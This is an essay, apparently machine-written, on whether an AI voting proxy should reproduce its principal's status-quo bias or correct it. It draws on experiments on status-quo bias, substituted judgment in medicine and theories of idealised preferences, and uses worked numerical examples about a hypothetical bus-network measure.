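# Should an AI voting proxy copy its principal's status-quo bias or correct it?

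## What a voting proxy is and what status-quo bias is

An AI voting proxy is an AI system that casts votes for a particular person or decides how that person will vote. That person is the proxy's principal, the term usually used in law and economics for someone on whose behalf another acts. Interest in such systems comes mostly from voters having too little attention to study a whole ballot, when software could read all of the material. California's November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions, as well as races for judges, school boards and water districts, and the official guide ran to 128 pages, according to Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. The political scientist who wrote it adds that most voters they know research the top of the ballot carefully, skim a few propositions, and then guess or leave the rest blank.

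Status-quo bias is the extra weight people give an option because it is already in place, beyond what its merits and the drawbacks of changing it justify. A proxy that predicts its principal's votes well will reproduce this bias along with everything else that shapes their votes. Whether it should depends on what it means to represent a voter faithfully, and people who work on these systems disagree about that.

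### From a person's data to a vote

In most designs, the proxy gathers information about its principal, predicts which way the principal leans on a given proposal, and then either votes or recommends a vote.

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, introduced one version of a voting proxy in 2018 under the name augmented democracy. In *Augmented Democracy*, he proposes that each citizen have a "digital twin", a personalised software model. Citizens would supply active data, such as survey answers and corrections when the twin guesses wrong, and could also let it use passive data, such as what they read and buy. The twin would combine this data with information about a bill before parliament to predict how its owner would vote. Citizens would pick the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could change it at any time. Hidalgo wanted these systems to stay unofficial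 and non-binding, as a way to learn what the systems would do. At the time, before large language models, he thought nobody could yet build a competent twin.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders go further in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025). Their proxy infers the principal's position on a ballot question from voting history and past conversations, and needs to consult the principal only when that position is unclear. Because people differ in how much error they will tolerate, the principal can set how often the proxy checks in. Most of this describes a system that helps a person decide. Schneier and Sanders also suggest, "far more speculatively", that the proxy could actually cast the vote.

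*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports work with Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo that built and tested the prediction step, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an online experiment, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The team trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from short profiles with details such as age, education and politics. The best model predicted about 77% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On left-wing volunteers' choices of Lula's proposals, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for a rule that assumes people always side with their own candidate's programme.

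The models were small, dated from 2023 and 2024, and had no record of the individual's past choices, so 77% is a poor guide to what a personal proxy could do now. The volunteers chose between proposals and were never offered the status quo as an option, so the accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the models picked up anyone's status-quo bias.

Working advisers also exist. The political scientist at Free Systems wrote out a philosophy of corporate governance with Anthropic's Claude and used the result as a personal delegate. The delegate recommended voting against a real shareholder proposal that Microsoft report on human-rights risks in its AI systems, and gave reasons that its principal recognised as their own. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing outside advisory firms with an AI system, Proxy IQ, for voting the shares in $7 trillion of client assets. That is much closer to binding votes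 at scale, but Proxy IQ is a personal proxy in the sense used here only if it follows each client's own views. None of these systems casts a citizen's vote in a public election.

The vote against the Microsoft proposal was also a vote to leave the company's reporting unchanged. The delegate's stated reasons were about ideology and the company's remit. But a person can have good reasons to vote no and still feel a pull towards no that those reasons don't explain, and it takes an experiment to detect that pull separately.

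### The road-safety experiment

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, ran the first controlled experiments on the bias. They gave 486 students, mostly first-year MBAs, a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. In one decision, students chose among four ways for a national commission to split its research budget between car safety and highway safety. Some students saw the four splits with none marked as the current one. Others saw the same four splits but read that the commission already used one of them and could keep it or switch.

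| Car–highway split | Share choosing it when it was the current split | Share choosing it when no split was current | Share choosing it when another split was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| 60–40 | 37% | 21% | 6% |
| 50–50 | 32% | 21% | 24% |
| 30–70 | 54% | 39% | 28% |

Support for the 70–30 split rose from 18% to 52% when it was already in place. The groups were small (only 28 students answered the neutral version), so the individual percentages are rough, but each split got its highest support when it was the current one.

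Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled all their questions of this type and fitted a line to the results. They estimated that if a share N of people would choose an option on neutral terms, about 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the status quo. An option with 50% neutral support rises to about 59%, one with 10% rises to about 25%, and one with 90% rises only to about 92%. The bias adds the most support to options that few people would otherwise pick, and it weakens where people have a strong preference. They illustrated the 59% with an incumbent politician facing an equally popular challenger, but said this was a metaphor and not an explanation of real election results.

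The finding has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the scenarios with two samples of American adults recruited online (311 and 316 people), after registering their hypotheses and methods. Participants first had to answer comprehension questions, including one on what the status quo was, which makes careless reading a less likely explanation for the results. The effect appeared in three scenarios and was strongest in the road-safety budget. It was largely absent from the fourth, a choice of colour for a new car. Xiao and colleagues suggest this may be because changing the colour only requires telling the dealer, the outcome is certain, and most people already know which colours they like. They could not test these explanations with their data, and they advise caution about calling the bias pervasive.

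If the explanations are right, a voting proxy will probably encounter the bias often. People would most like to hand over questions on which they have no firm view, and they are much less likely to have one about a public budget than about the colour of a car. There is separate evidence on how large the effect is on real ballots.

### Neighbouring ideas

Preferring current policy for good reasons is not a bias. Change can mean retraining staff, rewriting contracts, and months in which a new system works badly. The results of a new law may be hard to foresee, while the old law has a track record. Studying every alternative takes time, and someone who once thought a question through may reasonably stand by the answer. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried to exclude such reasons from their scenarios, for instance by making changes free. They conceded that they had not fully succeeded with the budget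 question, because a student with so little information could reasonably assume that the commission had chosen its current split for a reason. Some philosophers think much apparent status-quo bias is rational for reasons like these.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, is one possible cause of status-quo bias. If people treat the present as their reference point, they weigh what they would give up by changing more heavily than what they would gain. But the bias also appears when the options aren't described as gains or losses, as in the budget question. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concluded that loss aversion is consistent with their results but isn't the only cause. They also point to people's wish to avoid regret and to stay consistent with earlier choices.

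Inertia is a failure to act. It often produces the same outcome as status-quo bias because many things stay as they are when nobody acts. Each year, university staff in a national pension scheme could change how they split their contributions at no cost, and nearly all of those surveyed knew this. Very few of those who left the split alone had a particular reason. They may have done so because of inertia, status-quo bias or both. Xiao and colleagues treat the preference for inaction as separate from status-quo bias and cite evidence that the two can operate independently.

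Inertia and a pull towards the status quo are easier to tell apart on a ballot. Marking no takes as much effort as marking yes, so an inert voter leaves the question blank, while a voter pulled towards the status quo marks no. A proxy designer has to account for this difference, because a system that fills in no for a principal who would have skipped the question adds a vote against change that the principal would not have cast.

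### Copying the voter or correcting the vote

A proxy has descriptive fidelity to the extent that it votes as its principal probably would have voted. Current research mostly measures this kind of fidelity. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), for example, defines "individual fidelity" as agreement between the vote a model generates for a survey respondent and the vote that respondent reported. A proxy that leaves out its principal's status-quo bias scores lower on this measure whenever the bias would have decided the principal's vote.

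Normative fidelity means voting as the principal would endorse on reflection. Part of a person's preference for the status quo may be endorsed caution, such as a settled distrust of untested laws, which they would stand by after thinking it over. The rest is unendorsed bias, which they would disown. There is a hint of such bias in the 1988 experiments. Students who noticed that one option was labelled the status quo said that the label should not make much difference. In discussions afterwards, most students accepted that the group had shown the bias but were slightly sceptical that they themselves would. These students don't seem to regard the bias as one of their values, though classroom remarks about hypothetical budgets are weak evidence about anyone's politics.

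A proxy can correct a predicted vote to different degrees. Light correction removes only the effects of fatigue, inattention, misreading and wording. Full idealisation predicts the vote of a hypothetical, fully informed and reflective version of the principal. The closer a proxy comes to full idealisation, the more it has to fill in for itself, and it may do so with the model's default stance, which is the answer the model gives to a policy question when it has no information about whom it represents.

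Political theorists have long argued over a similar choice for human representatives. A delegate carries out constituents' expressed wishes, while a trustee uses their own judgment about constituents' interests. Edmund Burke made the classic case for the trustee in his 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol. He said that a representative should always put constituents' interest before his own, but should not sacrifice to them "his unbiassed opinion, his mature judgment, his enlightened conscience" (text published by the University of Chicago Press). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* points out that the two roles make contradictory demands. Hanna Pitkin argued that theorists should not try to reconcile them in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the common starting point for the modern debate.

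Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction to AI in *From Delegates to Trustees*. Their delegate model predicts how a given voter would vote. They liken this to behavioural cloning, which trains a system to imitate recorded human choices. Their trustee model estimates how well the voter would fare under a yes and under a no, now and in later years, and votes for the option with the higher total.

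The delegate matches descriptive fidelity more closely than the trustee matches normative fidelity. A trustee may vote for what it judges good for people even if they would reject it after any amount of thought, whereas normative fidelity depends on what this particular person would accept. Burke's trustee also served the whole nation, since Burke held that Parliament was an assembly of one nation with one interest, and that a member, once chosen, belonged to Parliament and no longer to Bristol. A voting proxy serves one voter and considers other voters' interests only as far as that voter cares about them.

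Both standards assume that the proxy has enough evidence of the principal's view. When it doesn't, it needs a further rule. Schneier and Sanders would have it ask the principal. A designer could instead give it a status-quo default, which makes it vote to keep current policy whenever it is unsure. This default can push votes towards "no" even if the principal has no status-quo bias.

### An illustration in numbers

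Suppose a ballot measure would replace a city's bus network. A voter would gain v from the new network, judged by the voter's own values, and would bear real burdens c from the change, such as learning new routes and paying for new stops. The net gain is v − c. The voter's endorsed caution e is the margin by which, on reflection, they want a change to beat the present before they support it. Unendorsed bias u makes them require a further margin. All four quantities are in the same arbitrary units, the numbers below are invented, and neither e nor u is negative.

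Both kinds of proxy subtract the real costs of a change, c, from its value, v, and vote yes if the result exceeds a threshold. A correcting proxy, built for normative fidelity, uses only the caution its principal endorses, e, as the threshold, so it votes yes if v − c > e. A copying proxy, built for descriptive fidelity, adds the caution its principal does not endorse, u, so it votes yes if v − c > e + u.

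If a voter has v = 10, c = 6, e = 1 and u = 4, the net gain is 4. The copying proxy votes no because it requires a net gain of more than 5, while the correcting proxy votes yes because it requires more than 1. Suppose a second voter has the same v and c, but e = 5 and u = 0. This voter is just as reluctant as the first, and would remain so after a long and careful discussion. Both proxies require a net gain of more than 5 for this voter, so both vote no.

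In general there are three cases:

- If v − c is above e + u, it is also above e, and both proxies vote yes.
- If v − c is not above e, it cannot be above e + u, and both vote no.
- If v − c is above e but not above e + u, the copying proxy votes no and the correcting proxy votes yes.

The proxies differ only in the last case, and always in the same direction. For the first voter, they differ on measures with a net gain above 1 and up to 5. With the same costs, both proxies would vote yes on a better bus plan with v = 12 and no on a weaker one with v = 7. The width of the range is u, so the choice of standard makes no difference for a voter without unendorsed bias.

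It can decide the vote for the first voter, so the proxy has to know which voter it represents. Their past votes would not help the proxy tell them apart, because e + u is 5 for both and they would have voted the same way on every measure that offered them the same net gain.

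## The case for voting as the principal would

A copying proxy doesn't need to know which of the two bus voters it represents, because it votes no for both. Defenders of descriptive fidelity think a proxy should not try to work out how much of a voter's reluctance she would endorse. *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?*, a proposal on Geneva's public participation site, participer.ge.ch, states that a citizen's digital twin should vote "exactly as we would do".

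### Voters don't have to justify their votes

If someone votes against a new bus network because she dislikes change, her vote counts as much as anyone else's. Election officials don't ask for her reasons and wouldn't discard her ballot if she gave bad ones. The argument is that a proxy should therefore vote as she would. If it predicts that she would vote no but votes differently because part of her reluctance looks like a mistake, it applies a test of rationality that she would never face at a polling station.

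In medical ethics, similarly, a competent patient's choice takes priority over what others infer from the patient's values. Annoni (2025), in *It is not about autonomy*, denies that acting on a patient's presumed values respects their autonomy. If it did, Annoni argues, a doctor could secretly give a placebo to a competent patient who would probably have approved. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, disagree about patients who can no longer decide, and want AI to help predict those patients' wishes. But they give clear priority to a competent patient's current choice, however well a deception might fit that patient's values. So even people who favour inferring values from data don't want the inference to override a competent person's choice, and most users of a voting proxy are competent.

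A principal who delegates hasn't made a choice on the measure in question, so a proxy that copies her acts on a choice she would have made. *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) argues that the usual reasons for respecting people's choices fit hypothetical ones badly. Choosing for yourself can develop your judgment, feel good and make you answerable for the result, and you are often the best judge of your own interests. These reasons don't obviously apply when someone else works out what you would have chosen.

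That weakens the anti-paternalist argument but lends little support to correcting the bias. A correcting proxy also acts on a hypothetical choice, and that choice is further from anything its principal has done. Its designers could defend it as serving her interests, but that defense is the paternalism she was objecting to.

A designer can also give the principal an actual choice. In the Geneva proposal, the twin tells the citizen before each vote how it recommends voting and why, and the citizen can correct the decision. A principal who reads the message and lets the vote stand has come close to making the choice herself, though if she never opens the messages, she has chosen only to use the proxy.

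### A voter's own answers can expose a bad prediction

A principal can test her proxy by privately marking her votes on a dozen measures, having the proxy predict them, and counting the errors. Gudiño-Rosero points out that one person's digital twin can be tested this way, but a political party's twin can't, because it must combine many people's views. The principal can supply her own answers, so the secret ballot isn't much of an obstacle, though people sometimes misreport how they voted.

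Comparing predicted votes with people's own answers turns up errors that nobody would otherwise notice. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras gave two language models the profiles of 10,912 respondents to American election surveys from 2012, 2016 and 2020, then compared the predicted presidential votes with the reported ones. The models got about 85% of individuals right, but the predicted vote shares of some demographic groups were off by 10 points or more. Asking the models repeatedly and taking the majority answer didn't help, because this can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time. An instruction meant to make the predictions fairer could double a group's error.

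Suppose a correcting proxy votes yes on a measure that its principal would have rejected. No one can tell from her past votes whether the proxy removed a bias or misjudged her. To find out, someone would have to discuss the measure with her at length and see what she decides. Researchers can do that for some people on some questions, but doing it for a whole ballot would take the time that a proxy is meant to save.

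A target that is easy to measure isn't necessarily the right one, and a proxy could score perfectly while reproducing every mistake its principal makes. The stronger argument for an easily measured target is that it acts as a safeguard. If one system votes for a great many people, it matters a good deal whether anyone can tell when it goes wrong.

### Correction gives the builder more say

As the two bus voters show, past votes can't separate the caution a voter would endorse from the bias she would disown. That distinction has to come from somewhere else, and in practice it will come from the company that builds the proxy or from the model itself. Some researchers doubt that there is a hidden true preference for it to match. Correction can only turn a no into a yes, so if the builder overestimates the bias, the resulting errors all add votes for change instead of canceling out across principals.

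The builder also decides what counts as an improvement. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compares a language model's party recommendations with the votes that respondents to a German election survey reported. For just over half of the respondents, the recommended party would have been a better overall match than their reported choice on three issues, namely taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change. But the model almost never recommended Die Linke or BSW. The researchers also stress that a voter's interests could depend on dozens of other considerations, including some unrelated to policy. Someone who votes on pensions, or on whether she trusts the candidate, might get a "better" match on three issues she cares less about.

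The builder of a copying proxy still has discretion, because someone must decide what goes into the voter's profile. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* reports that leaving out gender cut the largest error for any gender group by 42% with one model and 22% with the other, while leaving out race raised the average group error by more than 40%. The model's own assumptions can also fill gaps in the data. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model a representative's view as a weighted average of the person's preference and the AI's prior assumption, with more weight on the assumption the less the person reveals. But the builder of a copying proxy has to account for any mismatch with the voter's own record, while the builder of a correcting proxy can explain mismatches away as corrections.

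### Unequal treatment of voters

If proxies correct their principals' status-quo bias, two citizens with the same views and the same bias can end up with opposite votes because one used a proxy and the other marked their own ballot.

Correcting proxies could change the result of a vote. Suppose 100,000 people in a city vote on the bus measure, and 52,000 of them would vote no if they all marked their own ballots. If 30% of voters use correcting proxies and lean the same way as everyone else, 15,600 of them would have voted no. If one in five of those votes rests on a bias the voter doesn't endorse, the proxies turn 3,120 of them into yes votes, and the measure passes with 51,120. With few enough proxy users it would have failed, even though nobody's views were different. These numbers are invented, and real proxy users probably wouldn't be a cross-section of the public, which could make the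 effect larger or smaller.

Walker (2020), writing about medical decisions, argues that choice can matter for symbolic reasons, because it reflects people's equal standing as competent members of society. If a proxy changes a voter's vote while her neighbour's is cast unchanged, she could fairly feel that someone has judged her less competent.

On Walker's account, though, the opportunity to choose is what matters, and a voter who asks for correction has had it. Her neighbours can't easily complain either, since she could also have changed the result by thinking harder before she voted. The equal-treatment argument therefore works best against correction that a company or an election authority builds in for everyone who uses a proxy. It also counts against copying if a model predicts some groups' votes less accurately than others', as Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras found, because copying proxies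 then treat citizens unequally too.

### What medicine does when patients can't decide

In medicine, when a patient cannot decide and has left no instructions that cover the situation, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for them. The best-interests standard requires the surrogate to choose what is best for the patient, while the substituted judgment standard requires the decision the patient would have made if able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should then do it. A copying proxy likewise depends on a factual question about how its principal would have voted and a moral claim that it should vote that way.

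The standard has wide support. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a national survey in which American physicians largely agreed that surrogates should put what the patient would have wanted ahead of the patient's best interests. In another study it cites, however, 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

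Surrogates are also not very good at predicting what patients want. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, and separately asked surrogates to predict the answers. Across 19,526 paired responses from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin the law would have appointed, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help.

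Newer work has similar findings. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, reports a median agreement of 71%, with individual results ranging from 33% to 100%. One small study in that review linked earlier conversations to better predictions, but *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites evidence that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know". *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes from surveys and interviews that surrogates can't entirely put their own wishes aside, which may partly explain their errors.

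High accuracy can also be mostly chance agreement. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs in which surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, and the same share of surrogates predicted that they would. Two people answering independently at those rates would agree about 95% of the time. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the surrogates scored 0.18.

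The same problem arises in testing a voting proxy. If a principal votes no on nine measures in ten, a program that always votes no will match her votes 90% of the time without having learned which changes she would support. Testers would have to look at her yes votes separately, or they could easily miss that a proxy is more biased toward the status quo than she is.

Johansson and Broström found another mistake in a significant number of these studies. When surrogates said they were unsure, researchers recorded a prediction that the patient would want treatment, because doctors treat by default unless the patient refuses. But those surrogates hadn't made a prediction. A proxy would make the same error if it recorded "unsure" as a forecast that its principal would vote no, just because the law stays as it is unless voters change it.

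### Predicting patients with AI

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried replacing the surrogate with a crude rule. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Wendler and Annette Rid, another bioethicist, later proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of people similar in characteristics such as age and background. Critics objected that such a system would treat the patient as a member of a demographic group, regardless of her own values.

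Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) respond in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* with a personalised version, the P4. It would be a language model further trained on the patient's own material, such as emails, medical records, questionnaires, or choices in specially designed experiments. It would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how she would want others to reach the decision, and how sure she would be about both. A copying proxy would have a very similar design, with voting history in place of medical records.

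Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they haven't yet completed and tested a detailed prototype. They point to a simpler machine-learning system from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing and reached up to 70.6% accuracy. That is about as accurate as human surrogates, although the samples and questions differ. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people trained agents to make resuscitation decisions for them. They and their agents agreed 86.7% of the time, which is encouraging, but the group was very small.

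Accuracy may not be enough, because a prediction could be right by pure chance, as Starke and Jox (2024) point out in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*. In their view, respecting someone's autonomy means understanding and applying the reasoning behind her preferences, which only another autonomous agent can fully do. They also doubt that keeping a relative in charge would help, because they think relatives will hardly dare to overrule a predictor known to be more accurate than the family.

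Earp and colleagues reply that this holds software to a higher standard than people. If a husband correctly reports what his wife told him she wanted, few would say he fails to respect her because he never understood why she wanted it. Many patients can't explain their own preferences anyway. This reply answers the demand for understanding, but it is less effective against the worry about chance, because the husband has good evidence and a predictor would need it too.

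A voting proxy has clearer authority than the P4 and is easier to test. Its principal can authorise it, read its reasons and dismiss it, whereas many patients lose capacity without having agreed to a predictor. She can also tell it when it is wrong, which a patient who has lost capacity can't do, and even a patient who recovers may have changed her mind in the meantime. But the precedent is weaker because medicine turns to prediction when the patient can't choose, whereas a voter usually can and delegates to save time. Substituted judgment shows that "do as she would have done" is a workable and respected instruction, but not that a prediction is as good as asking her.

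### Tired at item 30 or fresh at item 1

Under substituted judgment, a surrogate decides as the patient would if she were competent, since she can't decide in her actual state. Broström argues that this standard is incomplete because it doesn't specify the hypothetical patient's degree of competence, beliefs, mood, or circumstances, any of which could change the decision.

"How she would vote" has the same gap. A voter might reach item 30 tired, skim the title and mark no. If the same measure had been item 1, and she had read the official guide the night before, she might have marked yes. Studies of long ballots suggest that position does affect real votes. Broström's ways of completing the medical standard have rough equivalents for a ballot:

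| Version of the patient | Version of the voter |
|---|---|
| As she was when last competent | As she was at the last election |
| At the height of her powers | Fresh, at item 1, with the guide read |
| As she characteristically decides | As she usually votes on such measures |
| Under idealised conditions | Fully informed, after long reflection |

Whether a proxy copies a voter when she is tired or when she is fresh can decide the vote. The first bus voter sees a net gain of 4, and she has 1 unit of caution that she endorses and 4 units of bias that she doesn't. Suppose 2 of the 4 units of bias come from fatigue. A proxy that copies her at item 30 requires a net gain of more than 5 and votes no, while one that copies her at item 1 requires more than 3 and votes yes. The second proxy still keeps 2 units of bias that she would disown. On a weaker bus plan with a net gain of 2.5, that proxy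 would vote no, while one that removed all of her unendorsed bias would require more than 1 and vote yes.

An AI proxy doesn't get tired partway through a long ballot. To reproduce its principal's vote on item 30, a designer would have to estimate how much the principal's attention fades by then and add that fatigue back in. Few people would ask for this, since a shortage of attention is the main reason to want a proxy. But leaving the fatigue out is already a small correction. Copying a voter therefore always requires someone to judge which voting conditions the proxy should reproduce.

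If a proxy may correct for fatigue by simulating a rested voter, a critic will ask why it shouldn't also simulate an informed one, or one who has reflected for a month. Broström thinks surrogates should imagine a patient who knows the relevant facts, has thought the matter through and isn't under undue influence. He acknowledges that patients in the accuracy studies weren't in those conditions when they answered, so on his view the studies can't show that surrogates got the answer wrong. The builder of a voting proxy could dismiss any complaint about the proxy's votes on the same grounds.

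The defender's best reply is to have the proxy predict the principal's vote only under conditions in which she sometimes votes, or easily could. She can mark ten clearly worded measures on a free morning, and anyone can compare her answers with the proxy's predictions, whereas nobody can make her fully informed and see how she votes. Correcting for fatigue or a misreading also requires no opinion on whether her caution is sensible, so any preference for the status quo that remains once she is rested stays in the vote. The correction also gives her little that her neighbour can't get by filling in a postal ballot at home.

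I think this reply succeeds for fatigue, inattention, misreading and confusing wording, but it is weaker on information. A proxy will have read the whole guide, which some principals never open. If the proxy votes as though such a principal had read it, it is no longer predicting what she would do, although she could easily read the guide once as a test. If it ignores the guide, it gives up the most useful thing it can offer her. The defender can go by her habits and give the simulated voter only the kind of information she normally looks for. Where her habits don't settle what she would look for, the proxy would have to ask her.

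## The case for voting as the principal would on reflection

Defenders of normative fidelity argue that the proxy has time to read the guide its principal left unread, and should use that guide when it votes. Someone who delegates her votes because she has no time to study them gains little from a proxy that copies her guesses, since she could have made those herself in a few minutes.

### Serving the aim behind a vote

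In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks a friend for it, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. If the friend hands over box A without a word, the friend has done what Fred asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

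Suppose the first bus voter skims the measure and would vote no because she thinks it ends the night service, when it actually extends it. She wants good buses, and the misreading isn't part of that aim. People expect a lawyer to catch a slip like this in their instructions, and they would be annoyed if the lawyer noticed it and followed the instructions anyway. On this view, a proxy should likewise pursue its principal's aims without copying errors she would disown.

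The principal never has to justify her vote at a polling station, but that rule protects her from officials, who have no right to judge her reasons. Her proxy works for her, so she doesn't need the same protection from it, and copying a mistake she would want corrected does not help her. This reply holds only if she really would want it corrected. If the proxy misjudges that, it has overruled her where she was entitled to her view.

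*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. A copying proxy follows revealed preferences, which are those a person's behaviour shows. A correcting proxy follows something close to informed preferences, which are those the person would have if she were rational and informed. The trustee model that Fulay and colleagues tested follows interests.

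Gabriel gives three reasons not to rely on revealed preferences. People want things that harm them, they want to interfere with or hurt others, and they adapt their wants to what they think they can get. Adaptation matters most for status-quo bias. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities can become reconciled to going without. Someone who has waited forty minutes for a bus all her life may vote against a better network because she has stopped expecting better service. Her voting record would then look like a steady preference for the current service.

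*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for aligning AI. This applies only partly to voting, because the behaviour it discusses is often a click on a link, and most people give a ballot more thought than a click. Gabriel also identifies two problems with switching to informed preferences. First, the designer has to apply a "corrective lens" to what people actually do, so the method no longer rests on observation alone. This gives the builder the discretion that worries defenders of copying. Second, well-informed people can still have harmful aims. That matters less here, since a voter is free to vote out of spite and a faithful proxy would follow her.

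A more fundamental objection is that if a voter's preferences are what make a vote right for her, it is hard to see what a correction could make more accurate. The philosopher David Enoch illustrates this with a watch. Cleaning a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch could never be wrong and there would be nothing to fix.

Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that the correction is meant to give people an accurate picture of their options. Someone who wants a thing because she has a false picture of it in a sense wants the thing she imagines. Likewise, the voter who wrongly thinks the plan will end the night service is rejecting a plan that isn't on the ballot. Correcting her picture doesn't require a view about how she should vote, just as people running an ice-cream tasting can have tasters cleanse their palates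 and vary the order of the flavours without any opinion on which flavour should win.

Sobel's reply works well for factual mistakes. It less clearly covers a voter who understands the bus plan perfectly and still demands an extra margin of benefit because it is new. She has no false belief about the plan, but she might reject the weight she gives to its being a change. To show that she would, a defender of correction needs some account of what she would think of her own preferences.

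### The ideal advisor

Railton (1986) offers such an account in *Moral Realism*, as part of a theory of what is good for a person. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of his own psychology and circumstances, and flawless reasoning about how to reach his ends. Railton calls this idealized person A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. Roughly, something is good for A if it would satisfy a want that A+ would choose for A in this way.

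In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want him to want clear liquids instead, even though he also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy them.

Railton asks what A+ wants for A, not what A+ wants for himself, because their needs differ. A+ already knows everything, for instance, so he wants no more information for himself, but he may well want A to seek some. Likewise, a fully informed voter on the bus measure would already know every new route, but she is advising someone who would still have to learn them, so the cost of change, c, stays at 6.

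A proxy can't adopt Railton's theory unchanged, because the theory concerns what is good for the person, and people also vote for the sake of others. A voter might support a bus network that she will never ride. The proxy would have to work out how her ideal advisor would want her to vote, taking her concern for others into account. If it considered only what would benefit her, it would be following the trustee model.

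### How far to extrapolate

Yudkowsky's proposal was for a superintelligent AI, and it concerned humankind as a whole. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes agreed. For a single person, he measures how far such an extrapolation has gone by how hard it would be to explain to her:

| Distance | The person's reaction | A parallel on the bus measure |
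|---|---|---|
| None | This is her actual decision | She marks no, tired, at item 30 |
| Short | She would readily agree if someone explained it | "You misread the line about night buses" |
| Medium | She would agree after long education and argument | "You would keep this network if the city already had it" |
| Long | She would find it incomprehensible | A vote based on ideas she has no way to follow |

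Light correction stays at short distance, since few people would defend a vote they cast because they misread the question. Full idealisation goes to medium distance and beyond. Light correction as defined here doesn't include taking account of facts in the official guide, but principals would readily agree to the use of many of those facts too.

Light correction and full idealisation can lead to different votes for the first bus voter. Light correction removes only the 2 units of her bias that come from fatigue, which is enough for a yes on the original plan. Full idealisation also removes the other 2 units and assumes she is fully informed, which may change how much she values the plan. If she studied how similar networks had fared elsewhere, v might rise from 10 to 13 or fall to 7. At 7 the net gain is only 1, which doesn't exceed the 1 unit of caution she endorses, so the idealised proxy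 votes no. Full idealisation can therefore move a vote in either direction, which removing bias alone can't do.

Much status-quo bias is probably moderately hard for a voter to recognise in herself. Like the students in the 1988 experiments, she may doubt that she has the bias, even if her proxy tells her that she favours the old buses because they are already there. Philosophers have proposed a reversal test, which checks whether someone who opposes a change would also oppose a change in the opposite direction, but she could dispute what it shows about her.

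Vivid imagination is hard to place on this scale because it can change a person's choice without adding new information. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes a man who knows that a $10,000 donation would save several lives but is still inclined to buy a grand piano. He has made no factual mistake, yet he would donate if he imagined those lives more vividly. A proxy could similarly simulate its principal after she has vividly imagined night-shift workers stranded at a bus stop, or instead a pensioner struggling with the tax bill. Whoever decides what she imagines can steer her vote, so this correction belongs with full idealisation.

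Even Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a genie or a superintelligence, because granting someone a disastrous wish after they have brushed off a warning wouldn't help them. But a voting proxy is more like the human helper, since one wrong vote on a bus network is rarely a disaster and nobody has shown that a proxy's distant extrapolations are reliable.

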